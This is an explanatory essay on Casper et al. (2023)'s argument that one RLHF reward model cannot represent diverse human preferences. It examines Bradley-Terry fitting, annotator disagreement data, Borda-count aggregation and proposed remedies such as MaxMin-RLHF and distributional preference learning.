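# The argument of Casper et al. (2023) that one reward model cannot represent diverse human preferences

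## What Casper et al. claim and the training procedure it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it mainly to turn language models, which first learn to continue text from the web, into chatbots that answer questions and follow instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys the method's weaknesses. Casper and 31 co-authors posted it in July 2023 and published it the same year in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Casper (2023) wrote that they had reviewed over 250 papers.

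Casper et al. (2023) include in their list of problems with RLHF that "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." They class this problem as fundamental, meaning that better RLHF could not remove it. The claim depends on what a reward function is and what role it plays in the training procedure.

### The three steps of RLHF

The first step is to collect feedback. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives a verdict, while Answer B lays out the considerations and leaves the verdict to the user. An annotator, usually paid by the developer, picks the better answer. Developers gather tens of thousands of such choices and merge them into one dataset of pooled labels, which means the next step uses the choices without any record of who made them.

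In the second step the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single number predicting how much people would approve of it. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

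The third step trains the chatbot, which researchers call the policy. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. A smaller weight on this penalty lets training change the policy more to raise its reward. Annotators take no part in this step, though developers may go back and collect fresh feedback. The annotators' views on the meat question therefore affect the policy only through the single score the reward model gives each answer.

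### One human and random noise

Casper and colleagues write the feedback step as their Equation 1:

yᵢ = f(H, xᵢ, εᵢ)

Here, the example xᵢ is the pair of answers, and yᵢ is the resulting choice. H is a human whose desires fit some reward function, and εᵢ is random noise. The reward model is trained to approximate H's evaluations.

Two annotators might disagree about the pair. Ana wants a chatbot to commit itself and picks A. Ben thinks a chatbot shouldn't rule on moral questions and picks B. Because the equation has only one H, the difference between them can only appear in the noise term, so Ben's considered view is modeled the same way as an accidental click. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same ambiguity once the labels are pooled, since a 70% chance of preferring B can describe either one hesitant person or a group in which seven people in ten are certain they prefer B.

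The authors present Equation 1 as the common way of modelling feedback, and they reject it themselves. In Appendix A they replace the single human with a distribution over humans, ΔH. In simplified notation:

Hⱼ ∼ ΔH,  yᵢ = f(v(xᵢ), Hⱼ, cᵢ)

Each piece of feedback now comes from a particular person Hⱼ in a particular context cᵢ, and v(xᵢ) is what that person actually sees of the example. There is no longer a noise term. Ana and Ben are different draws from ΔH, so the model includes a cause for their disagreement. However, the appendix only describes how feedback arises. Casper et al. leave the question of how to fit a reward model to such data to future work.

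### The argument in steps

The argument itself takes up one paragraph of section 3.2.1. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans differ widely in their preferences, expertise and capabilities, whereas the usual formulation of RLHF aligns a system with a single human.
2. Evaluators do in fact often disagree.
3. Condensing many people's feedback into one reward function "without taking these differences into account" is therefore a misspecified problem. The model rests on a false assumption about where its data come from, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.
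4. Current techniques treat differences among evaluators as noise, when they may be important disagreements.
5. So when preferences differ, "the majority wins", and under-represented groups may lose out.

The third step is narrower than the headline claim it supports. The claim is that no single reward function can represent diverse preferences, but the step is an objection only to fitting one without accounting for who gave which judgment. The fourth step holds only if the disagreement in the second step reflects real differences in preference. If annotators differed only because some were tired or hurried, it would be correct to treat the differences as noise, and no group would lose anything. The fifth step is a prediction about how fitting affects a minority, which Casper et al. hedge with "potentially".

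Just before this argument, the survey claims that even one individual's values are hard to represent with a reward function. A person's preferences shift with context and over time, the examples omit much of that context, and it is doubtful whether a single number can capture preferences at all. That problem would remain if Ana were the only annotator. The argument about diversity would still apply if Ana and Ben each had a perfectly stable reward function, because their functions could differ. The two problems are easy to confuse in data, since a person who wavers will also disagree with other people.

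### The evidence that evaluators disagree

For the second step the authors cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three papers. The tasks differed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors rank answers to prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The groups compared differed as well:

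| Paper | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separately hired annotators who produced none of it, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
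| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time, so all of these rates leave a good deal of disagreement.

The lowest figure, which comes from about 320 examples, is also the least reliable. Bai and colleagues suspected a poor sample, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Near-ties probably don't fully explain the low figure, since Bai and colleagues had already dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference.

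The higher agreement rates are partly a result of how researchers managed the annotators. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an author and a hired annotator picked the same Reddit summary only 38% of the time, though they were choosing from four. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by keeping only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Ouyang and colleagues also selected their main team partly for agreement with researchers, and its members were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Groups like these probably disagree less than a chatbot's users would.

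Other details in the same papers suggest that much of the measured disagreement has little to do with values. The researchers on the summary project had set the criteria themselves, yet they agreed with each other no more often than the annotators agreed with them. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%. Discussion tends to resolve oversights and close calls, although a summary of a Reddit post gives people few values to disagree about in the first place. Ouyang and colleagues also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices they had trained on. The drop is small, but this test would not detect a minority spread evenly across the five groups.

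Ouyang et al. (2022) reached a similar conclusion a year before Casper et al. They had paid for only one label on most comparisons, and noted that several labels would help find cases where labelers disagree and "a single model is unlikely to align to all of them".

The survey's remaining evidence, "distinct clusters of human feedback", comes from robotics. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) asked ten users to choose between simulated trajectories of a car and of a ball-tossing machine. The users' driving preferences were very similar, though the paper set two users apart, one who preferred a collision to leaving the road and one who would accept what looked like near misses to keep up speed. For ball tossing, it sorted the users into four groups, mostly by which basket they favoured, though the fourth group differed from the first mainly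 in being less sure. Ten users are thin evidence about a society, but this study has one advantage over the agreement rates. Each user answered 150 questions, which was enough to estimate a separate reward function for each, and preferences that persist across many questions, such as three users' preference for the red basket, are unlikely to be mistakes.

### Carelessness or different values

An agreement rate cannot distinguish random errors from real differences in preference. If everyone in a group has the same values but picks the wrong answer at random 16% of the time, two members agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. If instead nobody errs but 16% of the members hold the opposite preference, the same sum gives the probability that two members drawn at random agree. A developer who treats disagreement as noise is right about the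 first group but disregards the preferences of 16% of the second.

People forced to choose between two answers may also disagree because both answers were fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three answers separately, with three participants per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. Two people who had to choose between such answers could easily disagree without objecting to each other's choice. Chua and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of coexisting cultural viewpoints, but the percentage alone does not support that interpretation. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each answer independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers accepted by a majority.

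The developer can tell the two imaginary groups apart by asking each person the same question twice. People in the first group repeat their earlier choice only 73% of the time, while those in the second always do. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, found that those who hesitated, going back and forth between two responses, disagreed with others more often.

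In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for separating genuine preferences from answers given without a real opinion. They assume that someone with a genuine preference will answer equivalent questions consistently, even if the questions are asked at different times, in different words or in a different order. Someone with no real opinion will still answer because the task requires it, but will do so inconsistently. The researchers looked for this inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

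Some of what the survey counts as disagreement is therefore probably not a difference in values. But the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out like random noise, so a model that handles them through a term like ε is also wrong. Pooling mixes considered dissent with empty answers. Casper and colleagues object to pooling the dissent, while Ghafouri and colleagues object to pooling the empty answers. They acknowledge that their test can't detect annotators who consistently interpret the same word differently. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both will pass every consistency check, even though clearer instructions might end their dispute.

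Annotators' reasons offer a different check. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a hate speech dataset in which three annotators labelled each post and highlighted the words that decided their label. Among pairs of annotators who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same ones. Annotators who highlight the same words but choose different labels probably did not misread the post, and seem to disagree about where offensive language becomes hateful. Muhumuza et al. concede that three labels per post cannot fully rule out noise, and they did not test a reward model.

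## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer Answer A, which gives a verdict on eating meat, and 30% always prefer Answer B, which leaves the verdict to the user. Let d be the score gap r(A) − r(B), and P(d) the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. With plenty of labels, training looks for the gap that minimises

−0.7 log P(d) − 0.3 log(1 − P(d))

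The minimum is at P(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Undecided people who each pick A 70% of the time would produce the same pooled labels, and so the same gap. The gap reflects how lopsided the labels were (a 99% majority for A would produce a gap of 4.6), but a developer can't tell from the reward model whether anyone firmly objects to A.

The gap then goes into policy training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats feedback as a form of voting, give the policy that this step would reach if it worked perfectly:

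new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/w)

Here w is the weight on the KL penalty. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often, A ends up (7/3)^(1/w) times as likely as B:

| KL weight | Odds of A to B | How often the policy writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

At a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the split among annotators only because it started out equally likely to write A or B. A policy that began by writing B 90% of the time would write A only 21% of the time at a weight of 1, but still 99.8% of the time at 0.1. Halpern and colleagues call the narrowing at low weights preference collapse.

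Collapse is not obviously the worse outcome. If users divide as the annotators did, a policy that writes A 70% of the time gives users the answer they prefer 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. A policy that always writes A does so 70% of the time. Only the 30% who want B are worse off, because their chance of getting it drops from 30% to zero. Casper and colleagues say that a loss of diversity can be harmful or beneficial. If a model is 90% sure that the answer is "yes", they would rather it always answer "probably" than answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%.

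### Three answers and the Borda count

The survey's claim that "the majority wins" is therefore correct for two answers, but adding a third can reverse the result. Suppose Answer C is a refusal to discuss the subject, and 55% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45% dislike verdicts so much that they prefer even the refusal to A, and rank the answers B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, so it would come first under majority rule. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair puts B first, with a score 0.53 above A's, and puts C last, 0.99 below A.

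| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, and no set of scores could match all of them. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C. The predictions do match each answer's average win rate, which is 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C. With a KL weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy would write B about 99.5% of the time, so the 45% would almost always get their favourite answer and the majority would get its second choice.

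An answer's average win rate is its Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed as a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count when the data doesn't record how annotators differ. The theorem holds for unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

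Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change to any one answer's score must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of P(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share who prefer y to z

where z runs over the answers that y might face. The right-hand side is y's Borda count. The left-hand side is a function of r(y) that always increases as r(y) increases, and it is the same function for every answer. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

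A Borda ranking places answers higher when few people put them last and lower when they divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw this in a small simulation in which options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the users valued an option at double its number and half at zero, so its average value still equaled its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which puts these divisive options level with options that everyone valued at around 0.35 to 0.45. Yet the divisive options had the highest average value.

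With three answers, the majority's first choice can still win if the majority is large enough. In the meat example, A overtakes B once the group that ranks A first exceeds two-thirds. The winner also depends on which answers are compared. If the developer samples answers at random to form the pairs, B comes first only when refusals make up more than 10% of the sample. How often the starting model refuses therefore determines whether A or B wins, even though nobody ranks the refusal first.

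Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 55% pretended to prefer the refusal to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45% and A would come first. They would need to guess what others prefer and coordinate their answers, which is hard for crowdworkers who see one pair at a time.

The model fully follows majority rule if developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting. It then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so A comes first with two wins. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects reduce labels in this way. The practice also discards the size of the majority, so a 70–30 split is treated as unanimous. The fitted gap then no longer stops at 0.85, and only other limits on training keep it finite. Where each pair has a single label, as in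 most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, there is no majority to take and the Borda result applies.

The survey's fifth step therefore needs a qualification, because pooling doesn't always favour the majority. A minority may do well if its favourite is everyone else's second choice, but will do badly if its favourite is everyone else's last choice.

### How much people care

Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Casper and colleagues give an example in the survey's earlier section on types of feedback. An evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Comparisons favour A by 60% to 40%, although B's average value is 4. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in A's favour, and it would be the same if the evaluator valued B at 1.1 or 1,000 in those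 40% of cases.

The survey's example concerns mistakes by an evaluator, but the arithmetic is the same if 40% of people value B at 10 and 60% get nothing from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe such a case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who depend on the grant may not learn how they could afford college.

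In the Pell Grant example, a majority outvotes people with more at stake. In another of their examples, the majority and the average value favor the same option, but the model ranks a different one first. Sixty percent of people value option a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value option b at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average value and wins both of its contests by 60% to 40%. But b beats c by 90% to 10%, which raises b's average win rate to 65%, above a's 60%, so the model ranks b first.

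Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer should aim for. Averaging people's ratings only makes sense if one person's 10 means the same as another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They argue that developers shouldn't read a reward score as an average of how much people value an answer. Developers often can't work out that average from comparisons alone, whatever analysis they use.

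### Tests with a majority and a minority

These results describe an ideal fit. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence from trained networks. It compares its proposed remedy with a baseline of ordinary RLHF using a single reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews. Both groups in it were simulated, with labels produced by a sentiment classifier and a length count. The majority group supplied 80% of the preference data and preferred positive reviews, while the minority group supplied the rest and preferred short ones. After training, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Chakraborty and colleagues present this as a case of the majority's preference crowding out the minority's, but a short, positive review would satisfy both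 groups. A reward model that fit the pooled data ideally would rank such a review highest, because shorter reviews win more comparisons at any given level of sentiment. The model therefore probably neglected length partly because of how these particular networks trained, and not only because the data were pooled.

In the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices. They also reported a total, which is the unweighted mean of the two groups' figures. The last column here instead weights the groups by their share of the training data.

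| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Plain mean | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority appears by the time one group outnumbers the other two to one. At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than chance. Yet developers usually test a reward model on held-out data from the same pool of annotators, and a test set mixed 10:1 would give an accuracy of (10 × 0.716 + 0.420)/11, or 0.69, the same as the balanced model's. Developers can see the failure only if they know which group each label came from and report accuracy separately for each group.

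Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies against such reward models for three pairs of groups, and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with the original Tulu2-7B's from each group's point of view. At a ratio of 1:1, the trained policy won between 52% and 54% of comparisons when judged from the point of view of the group that was the minority at 10:1. At 10:1 it won only 45% or 46%, so by that group's standards the training had made the model slightly worse. With only 50 test prompts, a drop of this size in one pair could easily be chance, but it happened in all three.

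GPT-4 following a written instruction annotates much more consistently than a person does. The preferences of each simulated group are uniform and stable, so the experiment tests how pooling affects a real difference in preference, but it doesn't measure how common such differences are.

### A lower bound on the minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a distinctive group must lose something. They describe a reward model by its weights on a fixed list of features of an answer, and compare the weights fitted to everyone's labels with those fitted to one group alone. The distance between them is at least

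ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the data and D is a cap on the size of the features. ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the distance between its preferences and those of some reference group, minus the largest distance between any other group and that reference group. The idea is that the pooled percentages are a weighted average of all the groups' percentages, so a group that is small or unusual will find the average far from its own. As a group shrinks from half the data to almost none of it, the bound doubles. A further theorem turns this distance into lost reward for the group, with a bound that grows as the KL weight falls, in keeping with the two-answer case.

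The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a simple weighted sum of features, and one group that is further from the rest than any other. It also assumes that the pooled model reproduces the pooled percentages exactly, which the example with three answers shows is sometimes impossible. A more basic reservation is that the theorem measures a group's loss against a policy trained for that group alone. When two groups want different answers to the same prompt, any policy they share will fall short of this standard for at least one of them, whether or not it was trained on a single reward. Much of the loss the theorem describes therefore comes from sharing a policy, although Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF.

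### What a single reward model can keep

A single reward model can learn the preferences people share, even when they disagree about other things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied simulated users with different goals who all wanted to avoid the same unsafe behaviour. They proved that if every user prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one, a single reward model fitted to unlimited pooled labels will score every safe course of action above every unsafe one. This follows from the Borda theorem. When everyone prefers x to y, anyone who prefers y to some third option also prefers x to it, so x must have the higher average win rate.

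They also worked out how large a group must be to guarantee that its whole ranking prevails. For the three answers about meat, the threshold is two-thirds, the point at which A overtook B. With n options it can be as high as (n − 1)/n, or 90% for ten, although a smaller majority will often be enough.

Lin and Brown tested both results on simulated robots, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. In one task, most users wanted the robot to stand still and a minority wanted it to move fast, but all wanted it to keep out of certain areas. The reward model correctly scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also scored the majority's preferred speed too highly. When Lin and Brown relied heavily on this reward to train robots for new tasks, the robots stayed safe but performed well only on tasks that suited the majority.

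Lin and Brown designed the users in this study to agree completely about safety, but real annotators may not. The guarantee also depends on the reward model being able to score each option separately, and Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that the guarantee can fail otherwise. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score shifts others. The best overall fit can therefore rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. The proofs show that such cases exist but do not show how often they occur.

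A single model can also apply conflicting standards if the prompt indicates which one to use. Siththaranjan and colleagues began with Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Models trained on both kinds of label learned to tell them apart, because the harmlessness labels mostly came with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested the reward models on 187 prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the mixture.

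## Whether the limit is fundamental and what the remedies fix

Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF", and tractable if developers could reasonably address it with better RLHF. The test depends on what counts as RLHF, which the survey defines broadly as any method that combines human feedback, reward modelling and policy training. This definition allows any number of reward models with any inputs, but excludes methods without a reward model.

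Casper and colleagues add that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is soft. For example, they class careless mistakes by annotators as tractable, although nobody could eliminate them entirely. They also class finding representative annotators as tractable, because developers can improve how they select and train people.

The preprint's Appendix B gives a reason for each classification, but one sentence there seems to contradict the definition. It says that better RLHF can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, but that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the next sentence advises developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF or to compensate with other safety measures. The survey's discussion section and Casper's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute both say that RLHF cannot fully solve them.

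In Appendix B, Casper et al. give "Trivial" as the reason for classifying the diversity problem as fundamental, and add that it is "a broader limitation of AI alignment itself" instead of a fundamental limitation of RLHF. This reason fits the test for a fundamental limitation badly, because if no method can overcome the problem, developers cannot avoid it by giving up RLHF.

Casper and colleagues write in Section 4.1 of the survey that developers can reduce the majority-rule problem by modelling several evaluators explicitly, tuning models to individuals, or using more sophisticated aggregation rules. They argue that none of these could align one system with groups whose views conflict. Democracies also generally fail to align diverse preferences, but they tend to be more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. Casper and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask whether RLHF's way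 of combining preferences is acceptable.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans" covers at least four claims:

- One score per output cannot match two opposed rankings.
- Fitting a reward model to pooled labels discards disagreement.
- Comparison labels do not reveal how much people benefit on average.
- One behaviour cannot satisfy groups that want opposite things.

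A reward model that scores only the answer cannot represent both Ana's and Ben's preferences. Ana prefers Answer A, which requires r(A) > r(B), while Ben prefers Answer B, which requires r(B) > r(A). A reward model that also takes the annotator as an input can give A different scores for Ana and Ben, and so can two separate reward models. Both options solve the problem and still count as RLHF under the survey's definition.

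Pooling is a problem with how developers practise RLHF, and it is tractable by the survey's own test. Developers could record who gave each label, and the survey lists reward models that allow for several underlying reward functions among the ways to improve RLHF.

The limit on what comparisons reveal comes from the data, so it affects any method that learns from the same labels, with or without a reward model. RLHF can use ratings instead, but Casper and colleagues warn that ratings take more effort and that annotators often calibrate them poorly. They also class this trade-off between rich feedback and easily collected feedback as fundamental.

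Conflict between groups is a problem for any method. If Ana and Ben must share one answer to the question about meat, no training procedure can give them both the answer they prefer. Separate versions of the chatbot would help if each person cared only about the answers they read. But Ben thinks a chatbot shouldn't rule on moral questions, so he might still object to Ana's version.

Conflict between people's preferences is the only one of these problems that better RLHF cannot fix, and the alternatives cannot fix it either. But the argument in section 3.2.1 is mostly about pooling, so it shows a flaw in common practice. Classifying the limit as fundamental depends on the more general point about conflict.

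### What comparisons can reveal

Comparison labels do not record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.4 that, because of this, any algorithm that turns unlimited anonymous comparisons into one fixed set of scores will fail to rank the options by average value for some population. They also showed that ordinary fitting gets the order right if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild further condition. The Pell Grant example breaks this assumption because information about the grant matters a great deal to some students and very little to others.

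Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved a related result about the size of the scores. When two annotators each follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores, no algorithm can always recover the average of their scores, even with only two answers and unlimited data. The error can be arbitrarily large, even after allowing for a constant added to all the scores.

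Suppose two people together choose answer A 60% of the time. Each might have a score gap of 0.41 in A's favour and pick A 60% of the time. Or one might have a gap of 10 and nearly always pick A, while the other has a gap of −1.39 and picks it 20% of the time. The average gap is then 4.3 instead of 0.41. Raising the gap of 10 to 20 makes the average 9.3 but barely changes the labels. With two people and two answers, the answer they choose more often always has the higher average score, so only the size of the average gap is uncertain, but that size affects how far policy training moves the chatbot towards A.

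Casper and colleagues cite an earlier result by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), who proved that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context, because different mixtures can produce the same data. But Procaccia and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2022) obtained positive results when there were enough alternatives.

A record of which labels came from the same person also provides context. If each person labels two similar comparisons, a developer can tell whether the population is undecided or divided, because undecided people answer less consistently.

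Halpern and colleagues describe two papers that develop this idea, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues. Both assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, while Ge and colleagues assume that people always choose the answer they value more. In both settings, one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two answers a more egalitarian objective should favour. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preference types in the population.

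Comparing how much different people care still requires an assumption. If people always choose the answer they value more, doubling the value one person places on every answer changes none of that person's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who choose more consistently get larger score gaps between answers, so the model treats them as caring more.

### Remedies that keep a reward model

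Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting several reward models and training the policy to help whichever group is worst off. Their method needs to know which labels came from the same annotator, and the developer must choose the number of groups in advance. It has two stages:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then refit each model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat until the groups settle.
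2. Find the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest expected reward. Update the policy to raise that reward, with the usual KL penalty, and repeat.

They tested the grouping on simulated users split evenly between two groups, and it placed every user correctly after four rounds. The table gives each trained policy's win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, again judged by GPT-4. The second figure in each cell is for the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data.

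| Pair of groups | Max-min method | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the 10:1 column, where the gains look large, because the method appears to have learned from evenly divided users. Against the 1:1 column, the second group's win rate rose by 8 points in one pair and by 2 or 3 in the others. Each of the 50 test prompts is worth 2 points. The experiment also doesn't show whether the grouping step could find a minority that supplied only one label in eleven.

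The max-min rule ignores the size of each group. Suppose one group gives answer A a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the other group does the reverse. Without a KL penalty, the policy would write each answer half the time, whether the groups split 70–30 or 99–1. If both groups gave a third answer a reward of 0.6, the policy would always write that answer.

The rule also needs the groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons do not provide. Adding 10 to every score in the second group's reward model would not change its predictions, but the first group would then always appear worse off, and the policy would always write A. The published algorithm lists no step for setting a common scale.

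Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, point out that developers would have to collect data and retrain for people whose preferences match none of the existing groups. They propose a reward model that uses a few of a person's past comparisons to predict their next choice without further training.

Sun and colleagues proved that a simplified version of such a model, with a single layer, still makes errors about some people even after unlimited comparisons. The model averages a person's choices and converts the average into preference weights by a fixed linear rule, but the average levels off as preferences get stronger. If answers differ by +1 or −1 in a single feature, and the person gives that feature weight θ, the average is tanh(θ/2). A linear rule that is correct for a weight of 1 would estimate a weight of 4 as about 2.1. It would predict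 that the person picks their preferred answer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

Their proof doesn't support their broad conclusion that binary labels make this kind of adaptation impossible even for expressive networks. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of one person's comparisons would recover the correct weights, so the labels contain the information that the simplified network fails to extract. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, since response times carry information about the strength of a preference. They showed that this removes the lasting error in their model.

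Training with a personalised reward model is still RLHF. It lets a developer train or steer a separate policy for each user, which would give Ana her verdict and Ben his list of considerations. If users must share a policy, the developer still needs a rule for combining their rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, doesn't require a record of who gave each label. It gives every answer a distribution of scores. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A to B is the chance that a random score for A exceeds a random score for B:

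P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the only data are evenly split choices between A and B, equal means fit perfectly whatever the standard deviations, so the method cannot tell whether people are divided or indifferent. Comparisons with other answers can reveal the difference. An answer that half of people love and half hate will win about half its comparisons against both weak and strong answers, which suggests a wide distribution. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation, the method correctly gave the divisive options wide distributions.

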